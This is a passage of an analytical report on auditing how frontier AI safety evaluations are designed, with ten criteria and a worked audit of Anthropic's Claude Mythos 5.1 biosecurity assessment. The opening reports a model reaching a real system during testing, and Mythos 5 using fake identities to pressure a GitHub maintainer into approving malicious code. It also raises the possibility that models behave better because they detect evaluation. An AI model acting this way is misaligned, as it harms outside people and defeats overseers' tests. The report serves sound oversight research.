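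Anthropic found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The set included the fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained access to a real system in January. Neither Anthropic nor METR knew about the incident when Anthropic published its February Risk Report or when METR reviewed part of that report in May.

Anthropic found the fourth case while preparing material for METR. An outside evaluator can be useful before reading any transcripts, because the company has to work out what records it has. An auditor who asks for the records behind a design choice might have the same effect.

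Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known cases again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The search found all four known cases again, which is a small positive control. A search that detected only 47% of such cases would still find all four about 5% of the time, so this result can't establish that the search would catch nearly everything. The four cases also came from the same partner's tests and may have been unusually similar. The wider search is still much more reassuring than the first, mainly because it depended less on Anthropic's guess about where to look.

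Government testers have also had an incident. During a routine hacking evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub into approving malicious code. AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. On October 1, AISI described how it had changed the security of its evaluations and what work remained.

Testers who remove a model's safeguards to measure its full ability take on some of the risk they are trying to measure. A more restricted test environment reduces that risk, but cutting off the internet or other tools may make the test less realistic. Evaluators therefore have to decide on security measures and elicitation methods together.

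XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, and both saw newer models behave better. They disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they are more aware of being evaluated, and neither can easily settle the question. If the cause is awareness, repeating the same test on each new model could produce better and better results while the models' behaviour outside the test stayed the same.

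## Criteria for auditing how an evaluation was designed

Existing proposals and laws cover part of what an auditor would need in order to check who designed an evaluation and why.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check AI developers' safety and security claims. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company as well as its models, because harm can also come from internal systems, stolen weights or bad decisions. It describes four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence an audit can give.

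| Level | Time | Typical access | What auditors can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API; some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents |
| 2: moderate | Months or longer | Decision records, samples of training and testing logs, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice |
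| 3: high | Several years | All models, staff and safety decisions | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Active attempts to deceive the auditors |

Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026 and that the two highest levels would need new technology. METR's November assessment at Anthropic already had several features of level 2, including staff interviews and eleven weeks of work on internal data.

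An audit of who made an evaluation's design choices needs at least level 2. At level 1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, so they would learn only who the company says chose the tasks. At level 2, they read decision records and ask staff how the company makes decisions in practice. They also rerun a sample of the company's evaluations to check that staff ran them as described. They would still need a list of questions about the design itself.

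Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies and could get more work if audits became common. That is a reason to look closely at the proposal, though people with that experience also know best what auditors can achieve.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose a stricter rule in *Declare and Justify*. Regulators would require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts would review the justifications. If the justifications were inadequate, regulators could halt development. Barnett and Thiergart also believe that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, so applying the rule strictly might stop most frontier development. They would still want developers to run the tests. A developer with unjustified assumptions could publish its scores but couldn't use them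 to argue that its model was safe. An audit of design could impose that limit without giving anyone the power to stop development.

The law requires less than these criteria. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern AI and reduce its risks, according to Zhang, and the EU AI Act also requires documentation and transparency. Both laws and New York's RAISE Act build on the developers' own safety frameworks.

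These duties have had some effect on testing. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California and the EU, under which it engages outside evaluators. It now also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, a risk missing from the three threat models in its August Risk Report. But for chemical and biological weapons, the compliance framework uses the same two thresholds as Anthropic's voluntary policy, so Anthropic still wrote the definition of danger that it applies when complying with the law.

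### Ten criteria

The following criteria are a proposal. No standards body has adopted them, and nobody has tested whether two auditors would give the same grades.

| Criterion | Question | Evidence to request | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Decision record | Who made each of the four design choices, when, and what did they reject? | Dated drafts, minutes and messages | Nobody can say who made a choice, or staff wrote the record after seeing the results |
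| 2. Exclusion log | Which threats did the team leave out, and why? | A list of excluded threats, with reasons and dates for reconsidering them | No list, or reasons that would also exclude threats the team kept |
| 3. Open search | Did anyone look for dangers without being given the threat list? | The searchers' instructions, access, hours and findings | Every tester had the list, or the search was too short to find much |
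| 4. Task argument | Why would a dangerous model succeed at this task? | A written argument for each task, including routes to harm that avoid the tested skill | No argument, or an obvious route that the team ignored |
| 5. Elicitation match | Whose effort did the testers try to match, and when did they stop? | The attacker's assumed skill, money and time; the testers' hours and computing; a stopping rule | No named attacker, or much less effort than that attacker could afford |
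| 6. Threshold log | Did the team set the danger threshold before seeing the results? | Dated thresholds and the reason for every change | An undisclosed change after the results, or no way to tell what would have crossed the threshold |
| 7. Known-capability check | Would the test have detected the capability? | Results from a model or person known to have it | No check, or a test that often misses the capability |
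| 8. Interests | Who paid, who owns shares, and who could edit or block the findings? | Contracts, shareholdings, job offers, and editing and veto rights | A financial tie or veto that readers don't know about |
| 9. Dissent | Who disagreed, and how did the company respond? | Written objections and replies | Interviews reveal serious objections that the record omits |
| 10. Later comparison | Did the evaluation predict what people found after release? | Dated predictions, misuse reports and later test results | No comparison, or a serious miss that led to no change in the tests |

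An auditor would grade each criterion as *met*, *partly met*, *unmet* or *undisclosed*. "Partly met" means the developer has done the work for some of its choices or tests but not others. "Unmet" means the evidence shows the developer didn't do the work, or did it badly. "Undisclosed" means the auditor can't tell. Someone who has read only a system card will often have to choose "undisclosed", but an auditor with access to internal records should rarely need to.

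Auditors should judge an evaluation on the criteria relevant to the developer's claim, not on the sum of its grades. A developer that claims to have ruled out a capability should have good arguments for its choice of tasks, enough elicitation, a threshold set in advance, and a successful known-capability check. If the developer says only that it can't rule the capability out, and adds safeguards, weaknesses in these four areas matter less.

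A *decision record* can be short. A hypothetical entry might read: "March 3: the biosecurity lead set a limit of eight hours per participant. We rejected 40 hours because of cost. The product manager attended." From this, an auditor would know whom to interview and which alternative to ask about.

An auditor can check the *exclusion log* by applying each reason for leaving out a threat to the threats that the team kept. If the team left out one threat because it is hard to measure but kept another that is just as hard, it probably had some other reason for leaving out the first. The log could also record attackers that the team considered and rejected.

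The *open search* borrows from goal-free evaluation. Testers would get a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and a broad instruction to look for ways it could cause severe harm. If two teams worked separately, comparing their findings could give a rough estimate of how many dangers both had missed. Suppose one team finds 12 dangers and the other finds 10, including six that the first team also found, for a total of 16. The second team found half of the first team's dangers, so if it also found about half of all dangers, there are about 20, including about four that neither team found.

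That estimate will usually be too low, because both teams are likely to find the obvious dangers and miss the obscure ones. If the two teams found none of the same dangers, that would suggest many more remain.

A *task argument* should cover what would follow from a model's success at the task as well as from its failure. Once models routinely succeed at a task that tests a necessary but insufficient skill, the developer needs a different test to rule out the danger.

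The *elicitation* criterion needs a stopping rule because testers can almost always try something else. For example, the team might stop once it has spent as much as the attacker could, or once three new methods in a row have failed to improve the score. Either rule is better than stopping when the release date arrives, and an auditor can check either one against the staff's timesheets.

A *threshold log* should also record known flaws in a test before anyone runs it. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of how well the model could run a simulated influence campaign. The model's score fell within the range for the company's manipulation threshold. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Those objections are reasonable, but using simulated targets would have been just as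 much of a problem if the model had scored low. An auditor should ask whether the company would have called a low score inconclusive too.

For the *known-capability check*, the auditor should choose the control, because a developer could choose one that is easy to detect. A perfect result on a few attempts is weak evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a test detects a capability at least 90% of the time, the team would need 29 detections in 29 attempts (0.9^29 is just under 0.05). The team can easily run an automated test that many times but usually can't do the same with trials involving people, so the auditor may have to accept a weaker check for those trials.

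*Interests* include payments and shares, but also smaller things such as free computing or a job offer. The auditor should disclose its own interests in the same way. Brundage and colleagues also want standard terms for audits, so that companies can't look for a lenient auditor. They want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

*Dissent* is the easiest criterion to satisfy on paper, because a manager can add a mild objection to the minutes. Interviews are therefore important. Staff also need a way to object that doesn't go through the person who made the decision. A company could publish the number and subjects of the objections without naming anyone.

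The *later comparison* should have a set date, such as six months after release. It would cover known misuse and what testers can get the old model to do with newer methods. A lack of known attacks is weak evidence that an evaluation was good, because attacks are rare and successful attackers may hide their use of AI. But if a new method gets the old model to succeed at tasks it had failed, the original testers didn't bring out its full ability.

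### A worked audit of Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic published a system card on September 1, 2026 for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Its chemical and biological section is detailed enough to show how the criteria work. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons, and applies the corresponding safeguards. The more interesting claim is that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, the threshold for replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons.

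The grades below are based on that section and the published history of Anthropic's policy. "Undisclosed" means the answer is missing from those two sources, even if Anthropic has published it elsewhere or keeps it internally.

| Criterion | Grade | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | Partly met | Who chose the tests and the effort, and what they rejected |
| Exclusion log | Undisclosed | A list of the threats left out, with reasons |
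| Open search | Unmet | Testers who decide for themselves what harm to look for |
| Task argument | Partly met | A fuller argument for the exercises with people |
| Elicitation match | Partly met | Effort based on what the attacker could afford |
| Threshold log | Partly met | The expert ratings that would have meant crossing CB-2 |
| Known-capability check | Unmet | A world-leading specialist rated on the same scale as the model |
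| Interests | Undisclosed | Payments, shareholdings and editing rights for each partner |
| Dissent | Partly met | Disagreements among staff about the verdict |
| Later comparison | Undisclosed | Predictions and a date for checking them |

The automated tests gave Anthropic little reason to rule anything out. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' average. It did badly on one test, which asked it to design DNA that would get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. It met every requirement for only one of ten viruses. But Anthropic plans to retire that test because it doubts that the results show whether the designs would work.

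Anthropic also developed two automated tests for CB-2 with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model receives measurements of some RNA sequences, predicts the results for others and designs new ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Mythos 5.1 beat three quarters of them on design and 90% on prediction. In the other test, the model predicts whether altered versions of a harmless virus shell will assemble. Mythos 5.1 beat the standard software that Anthropic used for comparison.

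Anthropic clearly explains how these two tests relate to the threat, calling the skills early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient" for the kind of design work that worries it. Low scores would therefore have been reassuring, but the high scores don't show whether the model can do that work, so Anthropic's conclusion depends on the exercises with people.

### The exercises with people

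In the first exercise, specialists in biology and chemistry tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help. They rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert (3 on the scale), and the third gave it a 0.

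Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the individual ratings, including this disagreement. If the first two chemists did give a 3, their panel's median is 3 and its mean is 2, so reporting only one of these figures would have hidden how far apart the ratings were. The card doesn't explain the 0, so the disagreement could reflect different subjects, different skill at using the model or different standards.

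Anthropic notes that no expert has yet rated a model at the level of a world-leading expert, but this is weak evidence because there were only three chemists. If one in five such chemists would give the model that rating, a random panel of three would produce no such rating about half the time (0.8^3 = 0.512).

Anthropic also doesn't say which ratings would have meant the model had crossed CB-2. Crossing it might require a 4 from one expert, from most of them, or on several scenarios. But the experts had a rubric before they started, and most of the automated benchmarks came from earlier system cards, so the evaluation partly meets the threshold log criterion.

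The list of disqualifying weaknesses is less settled. Anthropic carried over two from its assessment of Mythos 5, a lack of original ideas and poor strategic judgement. Tests of Mythos 5.1 then revealed two more that Anthropic considers disqualifying. The model sometimes misrepresented published findings and was bad at judging how specific and practical a laboratory plan should be. These may well be serious obstacles to a weapons project, but if testers can add to the list after each exercise, they may always find another reason why a model falls short. Anthropic could prevent this by deciding before the next test which weaknesses matter and how much improvement would count.

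The threshold's history is also disputed. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic calls the May change to CB-2 a revision in its policy but a clarification in the Opus 4.8 system card. Mowshowitz also argues that the new wording wrongly assumes that a shortage of top experts is the only bottleneck that counts. Whatever its merits, an auditor can trace the change, because Anthropic dated it and made it more than three months before publishing the verdict on Mythos 5.1.

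The second exercise, run by Frontier Design Group, was more worrying than the expert ratings. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams did slightly better overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

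Anthropic agrees with Frontier Design Group that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise, but adds that specialists kept a modest edge because they noticed small technical problems. The model seems to have come close to standing in for an expert, but the specialists in the exercise had PhDs in the relevant field, while CB-2 concerns a small number of world-leading people. The exercise also involved planning a defence, which may be easier or harder than designing a weapon. Anthropic needed to argue more clearly what the exercise shows about CB-2.

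It also lacked a known-capability check. The graders may have struggled to tell the teams apart because the model made them almost equally good, or because their marking would have missed the difference between specialists and generalists anyway. A group of generalists without the model would help distinguish these explanations. If the graders rated that group much lower, they could detect a lack of expertise, and the model probably made up for it.

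Three more microbiologists working alone for 16 hours each would add only 48 hours of participants' time, though a group that small could reveal only a large difference. To check the expert ratings, Anthropic could have a world-leading specialist advise some red-teamers by text and see whether they rated that advice a 4. Dyno's results from 57 people are the section's nearest thing to a check, but they apply to a test that couldn't rule out CB-2. A more generous auditor might grade this criterion as partly met because of Dyno's results.

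### Effort, exclusions and interests

CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, and Anthropic's example of one has millions of dollars. In the main RNA task, Anthropic gave the model one million tokens and two hours of tool use, which is close to the human participants' time limit. These limits make the comparison with people fair, but the results are weak evidence of what a rich attacker could achieve. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models were still improving on hacking tests at 50 million tokens.

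There were signs that more effort would have helped here too. In another version of the task, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight reports from another model's earlier attempts, twice as many tokens and 24 hours, and it did better on every measure. An auditor would want to see scores plotted against budget, or a reason for stopping at two million tokens.

The testers also used an earlier version of the model with its refusals removed, which Anthropic suspects was somewhat weaker at open-ended scientific reasoning. Since weaknesses of this kind were the main reason for the verdict, the choice of version made a pass more likely. Anthropic reports seeing similar weaknesses in the final model and says the problem modestly reduces its confidence. The company also tried better prompts and tools, which partly fixed the weaknesses but not the lack of ideas and knowledge. It gets partial credit for elicitation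 because it published its budgets and the problem with the test version but didn't base its effort on the attacker.

None of the automated tests in the section covers chemistry. Anthropic measured the model's organic chemistry skills as part of its general capabilities, but it doesn't explain why it left such tests out of the weapons assessment. Anthropic may have had a good reason, such as a lack of tests that resemble weapons work, and could have recorded it in one sentence in an exclusion log.

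The open search criterion is more clearly unmet, because Anthropic describes what it asked people to do. The red-teamers could choose a scenario, but they knew the aim was a chemical or biological catastrophe. For the first time, Anthropic also had some of its own science fellows try to design an agent capable of mass harm, with instructions similar to the experts'. Using new people helps, but Anthropic still directed them to a danger it had already thought of.

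Anthropic names its main partners, including SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science, but doesn't state in the section what it paid them or whether it could edit their conclusions. METR (2026) needed only three sentences to disclose that it had tested the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, under an unpaid agreement, that it wrote the first draft of its summary, and that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on the final version.

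METR also said that its work wasn't meant to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic described the external testing as consistent with its verdict on automated AI research. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only the system card might think that METR had checked the verdict, so auditors should compare a developer's description of outside work with the evaluator's own.

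The card came out with the model, so it was too early to compare its verdict with later evidence, but Anthropic could still have recorded what it expected and when it would check. It soon had some relevant evidence about its other models, because its September threat report included cases of scientists misusing Claude for biological work. The cases in the report involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None involved Fable or Mythos except one case of illegally copying a model's abilities, so the report can't be used to test the verdict on Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic could check whether any of its evaluations of the older models would have led it to expect trained scientists to misuse Claude in these ways.

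None of the ten grades is "met", but several criteria require internal records that companies don't normally publish, so an auditor inside Anthropic might give better grades. The audit also can't show that the verdict was wrong. The experts found real weaknesses, and Anthropic limited the damage from a possible mistake by giving Mythos 5.1 wider biological safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5.

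The gaps still matter because Anthropic has already relied on the verdict. Three weeks later, it concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 hadn't reached CB-2 either, partly because the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of its disqualifying weaknesses. If the tests underestimated Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could have underestimated Opus 5.5 too. The phrase "several of" also leaves open whether Opus 5.5 had overcome some of the other weaknesses.

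### Cost and delay

A full audit of every new model would be impractical. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came out 21 days apart, while a level 2 audit takes months. METR had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 for capability testing and ran five tasks. If the same evaluators also had to trace the history of the whole design in that time, they would probably do both jobs poorly.

If auditors instead review one design for a series of models and check only the changes, they need a rule for when the original review expires. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to findings, which lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For example, an audit of a biology evaluation might lapse when the company changes the assumed attacker, gives the model a new kind of tool or finds that a test has saturated. The company could still release a model after that, but it could no longer cite the audit.

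The criteria also differ a lot in how much work they require. Keeping a decision record, an exclusion log and a threshold log takes little time if staff write down decisions as they make them. Disclosing interests takes even less. The open search and the known-capability check require new experiments, which might mean recruiting specialists or training a special model. Developers already skip some expensive work when it seems unlikely to matter. Anthropic, for instance, may omit uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier. The same approach would be reasonable here, provided someone other than the release team decides which models qualify.

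If a developer can afford only one new experiment, the known-capability check is usually the best choice. It shows whether the existing tests work, and if they don't, the developer can avoid spending more on them. The main exception is a new kind of model whose dangers nobody has explored much, where the developer would probably learn more from an open search.

### Gaming the criteria

A developer that knows the criteria can prepare for them. Staff might discuss awkward choices by phone, fill the exclusion log with trivial threats and record only mild objections. They could also run many private tests and show the auditor only the one with the best paperwork.

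Attestation would prevent some of this because an outside body would hold the original threshold and test plan. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own metrics and to protect audit criteria from gaming. Auditors can limit gaming by keeping secret which decisions they will examine, while publishing their questions so that honest companies can prepare the right records.

Random sampling is good at detecting widespread falsification. Suppose a company has altered the records of 10% of its many design decisions. An auditor who thoroughly checks 20 at random has about an 88% chance of including at least one altered record (1 − 0.9^20). If only 1% are altered, the chance falls to about 18%. A company that falsified only the one decision that mattered would probably go undetected, unless the auditor knew which decision that was. Auditors should therefore always check the choices that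 most directly affect the verdict and sample the rest.

Even then, as Brundage and colleagues say, level 2 audits can miss long-running concealment, because auditors at that level assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. The criteria would catch carelessness, self-deception and some opportunism, which may well be more common than fraud. They wouldn't be a good basis for trusting a company that auditors had reason to suspect of lying.

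Companies can also game the published grades by fixing problems just before publication. This is partly desirable, because a corrected evaluation is better than a flawed one. But readers would not learn how the company designs its tests when it isn't being audited. Auditors should publish the first grades alongside the final ones, much as METR did with the two versions of its May review.

### Audit as ritual

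The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become rituals that reassure the public without establishing whether an organisation's work is any good. Auditors often check the organisation's own systems of control instead of the work itself, and the organisation learns to produce whatever is easy to audit.

A serious objection to these criteria is that many of them concern records, and a company could keep thorough records of how it chose a useless test. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Program evaluation has had published standards for four decades, but there is little evidence that they changed practice.

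A power to demand scrutiny can also go unused. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust didn't request an outside review of the August Risk Report. The trustees may have seen no need, since METR was reviewing parts of it anyway, but Mowshowitz thinks they should request one next time.

A different doubt comes from Cotra's view that outsiders should produce and publish new evidence before they try to verify companies' claims. Publishing it would help other companies copy what works, since they learn about each other's methods mostly from public documents. It would also let scientists who don't profit from faster AI development help set standards.

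This argument is a good reason to give the most weight to criteria that produce new evidence about models. The open search, the known-capability check and the later comparison can all reveal that an evaluation missed something, even if its records are in order. The record-keeping criteria mostly help people understand why. A company that did well on record-keeping but never ran any of those three checks would be a clear case of what Power described.

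An experiment might show that a threshold was too high, but only records such as dated drafts can show whether someone raised it to let a model pass. An honest mistake can be corrected with a better threshold, but if someone raised it so that the model would pass, someone else should set the new one.

Auditors should also have to show that their audits work. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of public companies. Such a body could give auditors a realistic file from an invented evaluation with ten deliberate flaws, such as a backdated threshold or a missing objection, and count how many they found. It could also give the same file to two teams and compare their grades, and track how often audits lead a company to change a task, threshold or conclusion. If auditors found only two of the ten flaws, or if fifty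 audits led to no changes, developers and governments would be better off spending the money on more tests.
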